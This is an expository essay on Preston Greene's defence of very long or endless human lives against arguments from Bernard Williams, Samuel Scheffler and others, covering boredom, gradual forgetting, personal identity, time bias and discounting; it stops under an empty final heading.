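# Preston Greene on the value of very long lives and radical life extension

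## The question, and Williams's argument that a very long life becomes unbearable

Radical life extension means prolonging human life far beyond the hundred years or so that a lucky person gets now. Philosophers ask whether anyone would have reason to want this. Prominent philosophers from Bernard Williams in the 1970s to Samuel Scheffler in the 2010s have answered that nobody would, at least if the life were long enough or endless. Preston Greene disagrees, arguing that a life of many thousands of years, perhaps even an endless one, could be good for the person who lives it.

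Greene received his doctorate from Rutgers University in 2013, and PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists him as a specialist in the philosophy of action, ethics and political philosophy. His main work on long life is *Value in Very Long Lives* (2017). Three of his other papers are also relevant. One from 2021 is about the thought that nothing matters because it will end, and one from 2024 is about how much weight to give the welfare of future generations. The forthcoming "We Will All Live Forever" questions whether people die when their bodies stop functioning.

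In the 2017 paper Greene defends two theses. He holds that a very long life can be desirable if it combines fading memory, some ignorance of the future, and temporal scarcity, meaning that the person has limited time for what she wants to do and must give up some things to do others. He also holds that death's role in our valuing is only contingent. People in fact value things with death in the background, but on Greene's view something else could take its place, and they would notice no loss of value.

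### The life in question

Greene asks his readers to imagine a fairly ordinary life. A philosophy professor has 50 years left on her current contract. She expects to do something else afterwards, but does not know exactly what. She has already lived for a very long time, though she is not certain how long, because her memory is no better than ours. She remembers less detail the further back she goes, and beyond some point she remembers nothing. She may or may not die one day. She knows she will eventually forget the details of her current life and of the people she now cares about, just as she has forgotten earlier parts of her life. Many readers will consider this a serious drawback, and Greene includes it in the description himself.

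Three questions about the professor are easy to confuse. The first is whether a life like hers could, in principle, be good for the person living it. The second is whether it would be good for most people as they actually are. The third is whether it would be good all things considered, including everyone else's interests.

Greene's argument concerns what is possible in principle, so a critic cannot answer him by saying that the necessary drugs are unlikely to arrive. He says he has not taken up the all-things-considered question, which would include matters such as fairness. Cholbi (2018), in *Immortality Project Research Review*, a survey of a large research programme on immortality, describes a society where a select few live for thousands of years and everyone else gets about 75. Greene also concludes that we should take seriously the claim that present lifespans leave room for vast improvement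 "in the case of most individuals". A proof of possibility is not enough to support that conclusion. Gorman (2016), for example, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, grants that some people with special psychological features might enjoy living for ever, but adds that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

The kind of long life also matters. A person might live for ten thousand years and then certainly die. She might stop ageing and be safe from the diseases of old age, but still be able to die in an accident. Cholbi discusses this as "medical" immortality, and mentions the proposal to repair the body's damage as it accumulates. Or she might be unable to die at all, even if she wished to. If people need an ending in order to value anything, only the endless life is a problem, but if they run out of things worth doing, a long enough finite life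 is a problem too. Greene's professor does not know which kind of life she has, and Greene means his claims to cover both the finite and the endless case. In the 2017 paper he leaves aside heaven, reincarnation and the other forms of survival after death that religions promise.

### Elina Makropulos

Williams first gave *The Makropulos Case* (1973) as a lecture in a series on the immortality of the soul. Earlier speakers had tended to discuss whether we are immortal, but Williams said his subject was "what a good thing it is that we are not".

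The title of Williams's paper comes from a play by Karel Čapek, which Leoš Janáček turned into an opera. Elina Makropulos takes an elixir at 42 that stops her ageing for 300 years. By the age of 342 she finds her life dull and empty, so she refuses another dose and dies. Because she can choose whether to take another dose, her case is one of life without ageing rather than a life that cannot end.

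Williams thinks that anyone, not just a gloomy person, would end up where Elina did. His reasons start from a distinction between two sorts of desire. A conditional desire is one that a person has only on the condition that she goes on living. For example, she wants her tooth treated if she is going to be alive next year, but she does not want to be alive next year in order to have it treated. A categorical desire does not depend on that condition, so it can give her a reason to live. Common examples are wanting to finish a novel and wanting to see one's children grow up. As Gorman explains, Williams arrives at the idea by picturing someone who rationally considers suicide and decides against it. The desire that moves her to go on living cannot assume that she will, since it settles whether she will. Williams doubts that a bare desire to stay alive would be enough. Once a person is seriously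 considering whether to go on, she needs to want something to stay alive for. Usually she has several such projects, and can lose one or two without losing her reason to live.

Elina has lost all her categorical desires. Everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character has already happened to her. Williams calls her condition boredom. Greene objects that everyday boredom is clearly different from a lack of categorical desires, since a prisoner in solitary confinement may be desperately bored while wanting all sorts of things that he cannot do. "Bored with life" comes closer to what Williams means. Gorman takes Elina's boredom to be an emotional reaction to having no categorical desires left. On this reading, her boredom is permanent, extends to everything, and is accurate, because nothing left could hold her interest. This helps Williams answer the philosopher John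 Martin Fischer, who asked why an endless life should have to be free of boredom when people put up with boring stretches in ordinary lives. Unlike those stretches, the boredom Gorman describes cannot pass.

### The two conditions and the dilemma

Williams sets two conditions that a very long life must meet for a person to have reason to want it, which Fischer named the identity condition and the attractiveness condition. The identity condition is that the person who survives must be me. Philosophers call being the same person over time personal persistence, and Williams particularly emphasizes constancy of character as a requirement for it. The attractiveness condition is that the life ahead must be suitably related to the aims I now have in wanting to survive at all.

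Williams uses these conditions to rule out a seemingly easy escape, a series of separate lives with memory wiped between them. He does not need to claim, as some philosophers would, that the person in the next life is somebody else. Even if she is me, the wipe leaves my present desires with no adequate connection to anything that happens to her.

In *The (un)desirability of immortality*, Pereira and Timmerman (2020) rebuild Williams's argument in seven steps. A slightly shorter version that includes both conditions goes as follows.

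1. A person's character limits the experiences and projects that can engage her to a finite range.
2. Anyone who lives long enough will use up that range, by completing her projects or by losing interest in them.
3. From then on, either her character stays as it is, or it changes enough to give her new categorical desires.
4. If her character stays as it is, she has no categorical desires left, falls into permanent boredom, and has no reason to go on.
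5. If her character changes that much, the life ahead does not answer to the aims she has now, and may not even be hers, so she has no reason now to want it.
6. So for each person there is some point beyond which she has no reason now to want to live.

Greene points out that the problem would arise in any life long enough to exhaust what a person's character allows, even a finite one. This conclusion is milder than Williams's claim elsewhere in the essay that such a life would be intolerable, because a person may lack a reason to want something even if it would not be bad for her.

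The finite range in premise 1 needs defending, because the world seems to offer endless things to do. Gorman argues on Williams's behalf that the relevant pursuits are those a particular person can sincerely come to care about, given who she is and what she has already done. She can always take up Japanese or oil painting. But if she picks a hobby because she has worked out that she needs a reason to stay alive, she is treating her own interests from the outside, and Gorman doubts that such an interest could sustain her. After enough centuries she might run out of pursuits she can make her own, even though plenty remain in the world. This seems quite plausible for some people, but Williams needs it to be true of everyone. Gorman thinks he is not entitled to that claim, since some desires may be inexhaustible, so the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that one should not bet on one's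 own temperament.

Premise 5 depends on what it means to become a different person. If Williams means it literally, the premise is easy to accept, because the original person is gone and doesn't benefit from her successor's long life. But then he needs a very strict theory of personal persistence, on which changing one's projects thoroughly enough amounts to ceasing to exist. Pereira and Timmerman prefer a figurative reading, on which she survives but has become someone whose life means nothing to her present self. They support it with a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in which a twenty-year-old has an illness that will kill her within five years. A cure would give her about sixty more happy years but radically change her personality. She would hate the sports she now likes, drop her closest friends, and make plans that now strike her as bizarre. Pereira and Timmerman expect most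 people to hesitate or refuse.

Perhaps most people would. Yet someone who hesitates presumably sees some reason to take the cure, and according to premise 5 there is none. Growing up also poses a problem for Williams. As David Benatar has argued, small children have none of the categorical desires that they will have as adults, and it would be absurd to tell a child that she has no reason to live to forty. Williams himself conceded in a later essay, "Persons, Character and Morality", that a person might be unable to take an interest in a remote future, but regain that interest if someone filled in the changes "leading from here to there". Since a very long life would normally involve such gradual changes, the concession weakens premise 5 considerably.

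### Near, far, past and future

Williams has his subject ask, from the present, whether a distant stretch of life is worth wanting. Her answer may depend on her attitude to distance in time itself, and philosophers distinguish several such attitudes. Papers such as *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases* use the word "bias" descriptively, without implying a fault.

Near bias is a preference for having good experiences sooner and bad ones later, only because of when they happen. In *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene gives the example of someone who can have one cookie now or two tomorrow, and takes the one because it comes sooner. She might also worry that the cookies will go stale, which would be a good reason to take one now. Greene still counts her preference as near-biased if she has it partly because the cookie comes sooner.

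Future bias is a preference for having good experiences in the future and bad ones in the past, again only because of when they happen. *Bias Towards the Future* (2022), a survey that Greene co-wrote, gives the standard example of a painful operation. Most people would rather learn that they had the operation yesterday than that they will have it tomorrow.

A temporally neutral person gives an experience the same weight whenever it happens. Suppose two friends have to take turns on a roller-coaster, and the ride will be equally good either way. A temporally neutral friend does not mind whether she goes first or second. A future-biased friend may want to go second, so that her own ride is never over while her friend's is still to come.

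Philosophers have usually thought that near bias is irrational and future bias is harmless. In *Against Time Bias*, Greene and Sullivan (2015) argue that anyone who rejects near bias should reject future bias too, and be neutral about time altogether. The issue becomes pressing for a person with endless time ahead, who needs a reason to do something today when she could equally do it in a thousand years.

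### Two kinds of objection

Greene sorts the objections to very long life into two groups. Psychological-state problems concern the bad states of mind that such a life would supposedly produce, chiefly boredom. Value problems concern the worth of what a person does, regardless of how she feels about it. Scheffler's claim that valuing depends on having limited time belongs in the second group.

A life can be boring and still be significant. Thaddeus Metz, whose example Pereira and Timmerman report, supposes that Mother Teresa was bored by every moment of her work with the poor. She would have had a wretched time, but her life would still have been significant because of the people she helped. Conversely, someone whom a drug kept cheerful through ten thousand years of pointless activity might have an enjoyable but insignificant life.

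Williams partly fits both groups. He says at the start of his essay that a state without death would be meaningless, which sounds like a claim about value, and premise 5 concerns what a person has reason to want, whatever her later mood. But he argues for his conclusion from Elina's boredom, and Greene treats the argument as a psychological-state problem. To answer it on those terms, Greene has to show that a person could live for a very long time without falling into a state like Elina's and without ceasing to be the same person.

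## Greene's reply on boredom, memory and personal identity

Philosophers who disagree about whether a very long life would be boring have mostly relied on their imaginations. Thomas Nagel could not imagine becoming bored with life, and wondered whether Williams was more easily bored than he was. A. W. Moore suggested that the side a philosopher takes depends more on temperament than on evidence. Greene thinks these doubts expose a serious flaw in much of the literature, so he begins with an argument that does not require imagining what a very long life would be like.

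### Treating boredom like an illness

Greene grants, for the sake of argument, that human psychology would eventually go wrong if nobody interfered with it. He then asks how much control people could have over their states of mind while remaining themselves. Medicine already provides some control. A person with generalized anxiety worries constantly and excessively, perhaps as the natural result of her psychology and the life she has had. Medication reduces the worry by changing the physical state of her brain. It may have drawbacks, but nobody thinks it replaces her with someone else. Depression is even closer to Elina Makropulos's condition, since depressed people often seem to lack categorical desires, as she did.

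To extend the point to every bad state of mind, Greene assumes physicalism, the view that mental properties supervene on physical ones, so that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. Some physicalists also hold that a mental state such as boredom is identical to a physical state. If they are right, anyone who controls the physical state controls the boredom. Greene says supervenience alone is slightly too weak for this, because it does not guarantee that a physical change will bring a mental change. A technician could rearrange some neurons and leave the patient as bored as before. But even physicalists who don't reduce the mental to the physical accept that states of mind correlate with brain states. Given those correlations, anyone who could produce every possible brain state could also produce every possible state of mind. Greene needs nothing stronger, so a dualist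 who accepted the correlations could accept his argument too.

Williams therefore has to show that a person can persist for a very long time only if her brain has the properties that underlie boredom or some other bad state. Showing that boredom comes naturally is not enough. Greene finds no successful argument for this requirement in Williams or anywhere else.

The medical comparison is limited because treating someone's anxiety leaves most of her desires and interests alone, while keeping her interested in life for ten thousand years might require much more drastic changes. Removing boredom would also not be enough. Gorman imagines an eternally sleeping Sleeping Beauty who has never developed any categorical desires. She isn't bored, but she has nothing to live for. The technology would have to supply desires as well, and a defender of Williams could ask whether those desires would really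 be the person's own. Greene does not say how much alteration a person could survive. But his opponent claims that bad states are unavoidable, so she would have to show that a person could not survive any effective treatment.

She might try a narrower claim, that becoming bored by repetition is essential to a person's character. Williams requires character to stay fixed, so a person could then survive only if she became bored. Greene replies that actually getting bored would have to be essential to the person, and not just a tendency to get bored without treatment. This is hard to believe. People also differ in how repetition affects them. Greene describes someone who every day walks at dawn, spends a couple of hours in the garden and has dinner with a glass of wine at sunset. It isn't clear that such a person must ever tire of this, let alone that she would stop being herself if she didn't.

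### Forgetting

Greene's main objection is that boredom depends on how repetitive a person's experiences seem to her, not on how repetitive they are. If you order the same meal at the same table in the same restaurant as before, but have no memory of the earlier visit, the evening can still be fresh and exciting.

Greene argues that Williams overlooks this because he assumes that people who live for a very long time will also remember much more. Williams compares a world of such people to the Bourbons, the French royal house, "learning nothing and forgetting nothing". Taken literally, the comparison would require infinite memory and presumably an infinitely large brain. Williams considers only one kind of forgetting, a total wipe between one life and the next. Greene relies instead on the ordinary, slowly fading memory of his philosophy professor.

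Suppose a woman remembers only the last 200 years of her life, and her experiences recur every 500 years. In year 1000 she masters chess, loses interest in it, and gives it up. When she takes it up again in year 1500, she remembers nothing from before year 1300, so chess is new to her. It will be new again in years 2000 and 2500. Five hundred years of different experiences would be enough to fill an endless life without anything ever seeming to repeat. If her memory reached back 600 years, she would remember the previous occurrence each time. The interval between repetitions therefore has to be longer than her memory, and Greene suggests keeping closely similar experiences a few hundred years apart. Her character can stay the same throughout, as Williams requires.

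Others argued from forgetting before Greene. Belshaw (2015), in *Immortality, Memory and Imagination*, points out that he would be bored by a twentieth *Hamlet* only if he remembered the other nineteen. He proposes a "moving envelope", in which a person always remembers roughly the last fifty years and can vividly imagine roughly the next fifty. Belshaw credits a 2012 paper by Bruckner with a similar idea. Felder published another paper on forgetting in 2018. Greene's paper cites neither Belshaw nor Bruckner.

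Few published replies address Greene by name. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, listed only four citations of his 2017 paper in March 2025. The critics discussed below were mostly criticizing other work, but their objections also apply to his.

One objection is that memory does not fade evenly. Gorman, in *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, observes that you probably remember the day you graduated from high school, but not what you did ten days later. People may be least likely to forget the pursuits that interest them most, and someone with thousands of years of practice might even get better at retaining them. The chess player could then reach year 1500 having forgotten five centuries of everyday events but not the chess. This is a good objection to relying on natural memory. Greene could answer that people would adjust their memories if necessary, since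 he already assumes that they can adjust their brains. But then they would be forgetting on purpose, which many people find more disturbing.

### Learning chess again

Gorman illustrates why by imagining that you tell a therapist that nothing in life interests you any more. The only help she can offer is a pill that erases part of your memory so that you can enjoy the same things again. Gorman argues that if this offer bothers you, you should worry that relearning chess would also come to feel futile, and that this feeling would spoil your interest in it. A stronger pill could make you forget that you had erased anything, but Gorman thinks you might not survive such a large break in your psychology.

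The therapist's patient has already run out of interests and takes the pill as a remedy, whereas the woman in the example forgets gradually and never runs out. She also doesn't need to deceive herself. Belshaw says that someone with a moving envelope would know that he had seen *Hamlet* hundreds of times but wouldn't remember it. Still, she knows that chess interests her only because she has forgotten it. Some people would mind this and others wouldn't, much as some people reread *Harry Potter* whenever their memory of it starts to fade and others see no point. Gorman thinks it would be hard to know in advance how one would react.

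Pereira and Timmerman report that Roy Perrett finds a life of this kind "nauseating" because the person keeps forgetting her progress, so every goal she pursues is either unreachable or one she has already reached infinitely many times. This overstates the problem, since anyone who was born has lived for only a finite time, however long her future, and so has reached each goal only finitely often. Greene instead objects that Perrett, like Williams, thinks in terms of complete memory wipes. But even a modest number of repetitions might be disheartening. Pereira and Timmerman suggest that after a few thousand years you might wonder how many times you had read the same books.

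David Blumenfeld thinks that real novelty is centrally important in life, and that many people want to achieve something new rather than just have the experience of doing so. On his view, a person who had used up real novelty could reasonably choose to stop living. Greene replies that going on would not destroy the value of what she had already done. That seems right, but it doesn't show that her later centuries would add value. She is enjoying herself, so the question is now what her activities are worth, and control over brain states doesn't help with that.

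Some philosophers think that people could avoid boredom without forgetting anything. John Martin Fischer distinguishes pleasures that people want only once or a few times, such as climbing Everest, from those they can repeat indefinitely if they space them out, such as listening to a favourite song. Neil Levy suggests that the pursuits of truth and justice never end. Gorman gives the example of a painter who wants to paint her best painting yet and can always aim to do better. Shelly Kagan doubts that such projects would hold anyone's interest for ever. After billions of great works of art, he thinks, there would still be works you had not seen, but none "new in a way that can still engage you afresh". Forgetting helps Greene's case because it can prevent boredom even if Kagan is right.

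### Whether the same person survives

Greene next asks whether someone who forgets so much could still be the same person. If being the same person consists in having the same living body, they could, since a body can survive any amount of forgetting. The conditions set by theories based on memory are harder to meet.

The chess player's memory reaches back 200 years. In year 1150 of her life she remembers year 1000, and in year 1300 she remembers year 1150 but nothing of year 1000. Philosophers call the direct link between a stage of life and an earlier stage the person remembers memory connectedness. Years 1000 and 1300 lack that link, but they still have memory continuity, which requires only a chain of overlapping memories, because year 1150 connects them.

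If persistence required connectedness, C would be the same person as B, and B the same person as A, yet C would not be the same person as A. This breaks a basic rule of identity and is a standard reason for preferring continuity. Greene welcomes that preference because gradual forgetting preserves continuity back to the beginning of a person's life.

David Lewis and Theodore Sider have shown how to keep the stricter requirement without contradiction. Both hold that people have parts spread out in time as well as in space. Lewis identifies a person with the largest possible collection of suitably related stages, and allows these collections to overlap. If the stages must remember each other directly, A and B belong to one person, and B and C belong to another. Lewis accepts that Methuselah, who lived for 969 years according to the Bible, might have been many overlapping people. Sider instead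 identifies a person with a single stage. Saying that she will do something later means that a suitably related later stage, her "counterpart", does it. Under the stricter requirement, C is a counterpart of B, and B of A, but C is not a counterpart of A.

On either view, if direct memory is necessary to connect a person's stages, forgetting does not give anyone a very long life. Greene has two answers. First, neither Lewis nor Sider thinks that memory is the only connection between stages, so a woman who kept her character might remain connected to A after she had forgotten it. Second, even if direct memory were necessary, that alone would not make boredom inevitable, since people could still alter their brains to prevent it. The second answer seems weaker for endless lives, because a finite brain could not hold a memory of every stage of an endless life. On this theory, nobody could live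 one, whether or not they would get bored.

Other theorists accept chains of psychological links that include character and intentions as well as memories. Greene admits that some brain alterations might be too extreme for these theorists, but he thinks this is unlikely to matter as long as the person at each stage perfectly remembers the stage just before it.

The psychologist Edelman (2018), in *Identity, Immortality, Happiness*, does not think a chain is enough to preserve identity. He argues that nobody can have all three of an indefinitely long life, an intact identity, and the happiness that comes from discovering new things. Memory is finite, so someone who keeps seeking novelty will eventually lose old memories, which he thinks are partly what makes her who she is. Greene agrees that this forgetting would happen but disagrees that it is a loss of self. Edelman's conclusion depends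 on defining identity as something that accumulates. He makes an exception for normal forgetting, but that exception is large, since most adults remember little of being five.

In a later chapter, *What Matters in Psychological Continuity* (2022), Greene and Sullivan go much further in the opposite direction, suggesting that changes to memory and personality do not threaten psychological continuity at all. They draw on reports from Tibetan Buddhist meditators that people mistakenly identify with their thoughts, memories and emotions. When a song is stuck in your head, you notice it playing without feeling that you are the one singing. Experienced meditators say that all thoughts arise like this. Greene and Sullivan call the awareness that notices them "ur-experience", and propose that its connectedness is what matters in survival.

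Greene and Sullivan also question the intuitions behind McMahan's case of the life-saving cure, which in his original version causes total amnesia and a change of personality. They compare it with a working-class eighteen-year-old winning a scholarship to an elite university, where her personality, desires and values will change permanently within five years. Hardly anyone would consider this equivalent to dying. They suspect that people recoil from the cure partly because it involves illness, which should be irrelevant to whether the same person survives.

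This comparison is not entirely fair, because the student keeps her memories and the patient loses all of hers. The positive proposal is also underdeveloped. Greene and Sullivan decline to say what ur-experience is like, and without some account of it we cannot tell what makes tomorrow's ur-experience mine rather than yours. But they present the proposal as a subject for further study, and Greene's 2017 argument doesn't depend on it. If the proposal is correct, no amount of forgetting could end a person's existence.

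### Wanting a future one will not remember

Even if the woman survives to year 1300, her life then may not meet Williams's attractiveness condition, which ties the life ahead to her present aims, because after three centuries of gradual forgetting she would remember no more of A than she would after a memory wipe.

Whether this matters depends on what she wants. If she loves chess and her character stays the same, she can look forward to loving it again. But if she wants to see her daughter flourish, she can't look forward to that in the same way, because her daughter will mean nothing to her at C. A constant character preserves general interests but not attachments to particular people, and those attachments are among the strongest reasons anyone has to go on living.

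Belshaw thinks Williams's condition is too demanding. He imagines Max, who wants to be alive in 30 years' time, expects that he will then have desires about the 30 years after that, and so on without end. Max has a reason to take the elixir although he has no plans for the distant future. This suggests a way for gradual forgetting to succeed where a memory wipe fails. At A the woman cares about herself at B, and she knows that at B she will have plans that reach towards C, so at A she has a reason not to want those plans cut short. A wipe breaks this chain of concern, because the plans she has just before it mean nothing to her just after. So gradual forgetting can meet Williams's condition if such a chain is enough, but not if life in each distant year must directly satisfy desires she has today.

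Sophie-Grace Chappell defends something like the chain, comparing a person's successive projects to the overlapping threads of a rope. Marya Schechtman objects that a person can be "robbed of her identity slowly as well as quickly". Pereira and Timmerman give examples: someone might gradually become a political extremist or become obsessed with golf. They note that "robbed" is a loaded word, since many gradual changes are welcome. Derek Parfit's generous young nobleman, who fears he will become greedy with age, surely has some reason not to want that future, however slowly he changes. A chain of concern gives a person a reason to go on, but other reasons can outweigh it. Greene can avoid Schechtman's objection by keeping the woman's character constant, although that creates a different problem.

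### A changing world

The world around Elina will not stay constant. Behrendt (2022), in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be*, finds this problem in a short, mostly overlooked passage of Williams's essay. Williams says that if Elina's experiences were very varied instead of repetitive, she could keep a fixed character only by becoming detached from them. Behrendt calls the result alienation and connects it with the familiar complaint that things are getting worse. Printed books disappear, box stores fill small towns, and young people have never heard of your music. You can still play your CDs at home, but part of what they meant to you depended on other people caring about them too.

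Alienation differs from boredom in that a bored person has run out of categorical desires, whereas an alienated person still has hers and withdraws from the world to protect them. Forgetting would only partly relieve alienation. It would limit how much lost history the chess player could regret, but people already feel alienated in their seventies, and she remembers 200 years. If her character is fixed, she may also keep her old tastes after she has forgotten the world in which others shared them. Greene could either let her character change gradually, which would reopen Schechtman's objection, or treat alienation like any other bad state of mind. Behrendt does not claim that alienation is inevitable, and allows that some people tolerate change well.

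### The mere possibility of living too long

Hauskeller (2021), in *When Death Comes Too Late*, argues that Williams does not need to show that we will inevitably run out of things to live for. On his reading, Williams needs to claim only that this is conceivable and that, if it happens, we will have died too late. Greene's arguments do not refute these claims, because showing that a person can avoid a bad outcome does not show that she will.

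But an eighty-year-old might also run out of things to live for before she turns ninety, and few people would call that a good reason for her not to want the extra ten years. The possibility also matters less if a person can choose to die. Belshaw argues that the risk of boredom is then manageable, and that only a life one cannot end requires a guarantee against it. But he thinks a person who could live forever may stay alive too long. Someone with five bleak years left may reasonably give up on them, but someone with forever ahead of her will find it hard not to suspect that things will eventually improve.

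Pereira and Timmerman add that refusing an endless life is also risky, since one might miss out on infinite good. Gorman doubts that anyone can weigh these risks. Even a 3% chance of an infinitely bad outcome contributes minus infinity to the expected value, while a 97% chance of an infinitely good one contributes plus infinity, so the total is undefined. A life of ten thousand years avoids this problem because both the possible boredom and the possible good are finite.

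## Whether a life needs death in order to have value

Greene's answer to the boredom objection concerns only how a long life feels to the person living it. To show that a long life can also have value, he starts with ordinary lives that his critics already consider valuable and changes only how they end.

### Pleasure instead of death

Greene asks you to imagine living exactly the life you will in fact live, except that at the moment you would have died, you instead retire to a "pleasure machine" that keeps you euphoric, either permanently or for a very long but finite time. He calls this the basic alternative to a short life and bases his argument on it.

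1. An ordinary life that ends in death can have value.
2. The basic alternative contains the whole of such a life, followed by pleasure instead of nothing.
3. Pleasure at the end does not destroy the value of what came before.
4. So the basic alternative keeps the value of the ordinary life.
5. The basic alternative is very long, and may be endless.
6. So a very long or endless life can have value.

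Critics of long life accept premise 1, so they have to attack premise 3. This is difficult because even people who think euphoria is worthless rarely think it is worse than experiencing nothing. Critics also have to explain why pleasure destroys the value of earlier activities when death does not. If a long period of bliss after a woman's career building bridges would make her work worthless, it is hard to see why permanent unconsciousness would not. A critic who says both would is a nihilist about ordinary lives and no longer has a special objection to long ones.

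One might object that existing in a pleasure machine is not living a life. Greene replies that the person would still exist and have experiences, so the example at least shows that a very long succession of experiences can be valuable. For anyone not satisfied by this, he replaces the pleasure machine with Robert Nozick's experience machine, which provides a complete simulated life. Nozick argued that a life outside the machine is better even if it is less pleasant, but he didn't claim that life inside is worse than death. Greene can grant that the simulated years are worth nothing, since premise 3 is only about the years before them.

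Greene mentions, but does not discuss, the view that a valuable life must have a certain shape or narrative structure, which includes an ending. Someone who held this view could say that endless bliss ruins this structure. But if a scientist spent her last ten years in contented dementia, we wouldn't usually think that those years cancelled the value of her discoveries, even if we thought her life would have gone better without them.

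A more modest critic could accept the whole argument but say that extra time eventually stops adding value. Ben Bramble, for example, holds that repeated pleasures add nothing to a person's lifetime welfare, which might limit how much good the machine could do. Blumenfeld's emphasis on real novelty has a similar effect. Greene says refuting this view is beyond the scope of his paper, and rightly notes that it doesn't make the longer life worse than the shorter one. But if the added years are worth nothing, the basic alternative is only as good as an ordinary life, so nobody has a reason to prefer it.

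### Why limited time might matter

In the basic alternative, you live just as you do now until you enter the machine, presumably expecting to die. Someone could therefore say that the early years have value only because you lived them as a mortal. Samuel Scheffler defends a view like this in his book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). In *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, he says that it is reasonable to fear death, but that we need to die to stay confident that our activities are worthwhile.

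Scheffler's main argument is that we value things partly by giving them priority, and that we need priorities because our time is limited. A person with unlimited time could do everything eventually, so she would never have to decide what is worth doing. Scheffler concludes that immortals would make no human decisions at all. He adds that they would have no concept of loss, illness, injury or danger, and so could not value health or safety. Oskam and Buben (2026), in *Bergson, Heidegger, and the Temporality of Immortality*, identify a further part of his argument, which is that we understand stages of life such as youth and middle age, and what to do in them, because we know roughly how long a life lasts.

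They also point out that Scheffler considers only two possibilities, that a person actually dies or that she cannot die at any time. His argument therefore doesn't apply to a very long life that certainly ends.

Martha Nussbaum made a similar claim in 1994, writing that removing all finitude would bring about "the death of value as we know it". She later became more sympathetic to immortality, suggesting that an immortal could always devote herself to promoting justice. Richard Wollheim focused on how an immortal would make choices. If she wanted to be both a surgeon and a concert pianist, she would only have to decide which to do first, while a mortal may have to give one of them up. Wollheim thought she would decide by looking for favourable opportunities instead of asking how much she wanted each thing, and that weather reports would therefore become immensely important.

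Scheffler's claim about health seems too strong. Suppose an immortal has a toothache that will last until a dentist treats it. Each day she waits adds a day of pain, so she has a reason to go today, even though she has endless time and the toothache cannot kill her. Scheffler says we shouldn't take for granted that immortals would feel pleasure and pain. But Greene thinks this doubt makes sense only if their brains would have to work very differently from ours, and he sees no reason to suppose that.

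### Not knowing whether one will die

Greene next asks whether Scheffler means that immortals could not have the experience of valuing things, or that their valuing would be inappropriate. If the problem is only the experience, an immortal could avoid it by not knowing that she is immortal. The immortal philosophy professor in Greene's example thinks that she may die one day, so she sets priorities as we do. Greene considers her ignorance a minor drawback at worst. A person who wrongly believes that she cannot die can still have a valuable life, and he sees no reason why wrongly believing that she can die would prevent one.

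Even after a million years, she might not work out the truth, because her memory fades and she doesn't remember how long she has lived, although written records could tell her. The greater difficulty is that Scheffler could say her priorities rest on a mistake. To defeat Greene's proposal, he would have to claim that valuing is appropriate only if a person's time really is limited, and that the limit must be on how long she lives.

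Small children are a difficult case for Scheffler. Niko Kolodny observes that they care intensely about their parents' attention, control over their surroundings and learning new skills, though they have little grasp of mortality, especially their own. Greene concludes that people can value things without being aware that they will die. Kolodny is more cautious, allowing that children might have some implicit understanding of death, or that their caring might not fully count as valuing. Scheffler could also reply that children learn what to value from adults who do know about death. He would then be conceding that an individual doesn't need this knowledge herself, but it would remain an open question whether a society of immortals could have developed our values.

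### Putting things off

Even if immortals could value things, they might never get around to pursuing them. Aaron Smuts, whose argument Pereira and Timmerman discuss, thinks endless life would be "motivationally devastating" because an immortal would risk nothing by delaying. Pereira and Timmerman reply that an immortal might still be near-biased, and so want good things sooner. Greene makes a similar point against Wollheim and Scheffler, who he says tacitly assume that immortals would be temporally neutral. A near-biased immortal has to weigh how much she wants something against how long she must wait for it, just as we do. Greene adds that if she gave no weight to anything more than a thousand years away, she would make decisions within the same limits as a mortal who expected to live another thousand years.

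He also thinks that near bias solves a problem that neutrality creates, which the economist Tjalling Koopmans called the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, explains that Koopmans was thinking of a planner who saves on behalf of a growing population and gives everyone's welfare equal weight, whenever they live. The longer the planner waits before spending the savings, the more people there are to enjoy them. Waiting is therefore always the better choice, so the planner never spends the savings and nobody gets to enjoy them.

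Suppose an immortal person can have a treat worth 100 units of pleasure today, and its value grows by 1 per cent for every year she puts it off. Each year she can only take it or wait. If she is neutral about when she gets the pleasure, waiting always looks better, so she never takes the treat. This is the worst possible outcome, although none of her choices looked like a mistake.

Now suppose she discounts future pleasure at a yearly rate *d*. Taking the treat in *t* years is then worth 100 × (1.01 / (1 + *d*))^*t* to her today.

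| Discount rate | Take it now | Wait 1 year | Wait 10 years | Wait 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 101 | 110.5 | 270.5 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 100.5 | 105.1 | 164.3 |
| 2% | 100 | 99.0 | 90.6 | 37.3 |

At a discount rate of 2 per cent, she takes the treat immediately. At 0.5 per cent, she still waits for ever, even though she is near-biased. She stops waiting only when she discounts faster than the treat grows, so no fixed rate is sure to be enough. Greene says that "at least a slight near bias" avoids such problems, but whether a slight one is enough depends on what the person is waiting for. If the treat grew by one unit a year instead of 1 per cent, its percentage growth would slow, and at a discount rate of 0.5 per cent she would take it after about a century, while a neutral person would still never take it.

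Ignoring everything beyond the next thousand years doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the immortal does this and is neutral between times within that period. Today she would most like to have the treat in a thousand years, when it will be worth about two million. But next year she will again want to wait a thousand years, and so on for ever. A mortal with a thousand years to live eventually reaches her last year and takes the treat. The immortal always has another thousand years ahead of her, so her situation resembles the mortal's at any one moment but not over time.

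John Martin Fischer and Ben Mitchell-Yellin answer Smuts differently. They argue that a person who is free of ageing and disease could still be hit by a bus, so she can't assume that she will always have another chance. This gives her a reason to hurry even if she has no near bias. As Podgorski notes in *Rationality and Time Bias* (2025), it is uncontroversial that we may prefer a sooner pleasure because a later one is less certain.

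The risk of dying may be too small to stop her waiting, though. If she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year, waiting a year multiplies the expected value of the treat by 1.01 × 0.999, or about 1.009, so she keeps waiting until an accident kills her. For her to take the treat now, the risk would have to be about 1 per cent a year, and she would then live only about another century on average. This is an extreme case, because few real pleasures improve by a fixed percentage for ever, but it shows that being able to die doesn't guarantee that a person will stop putting things off.

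### Whether Greene can allow near bias

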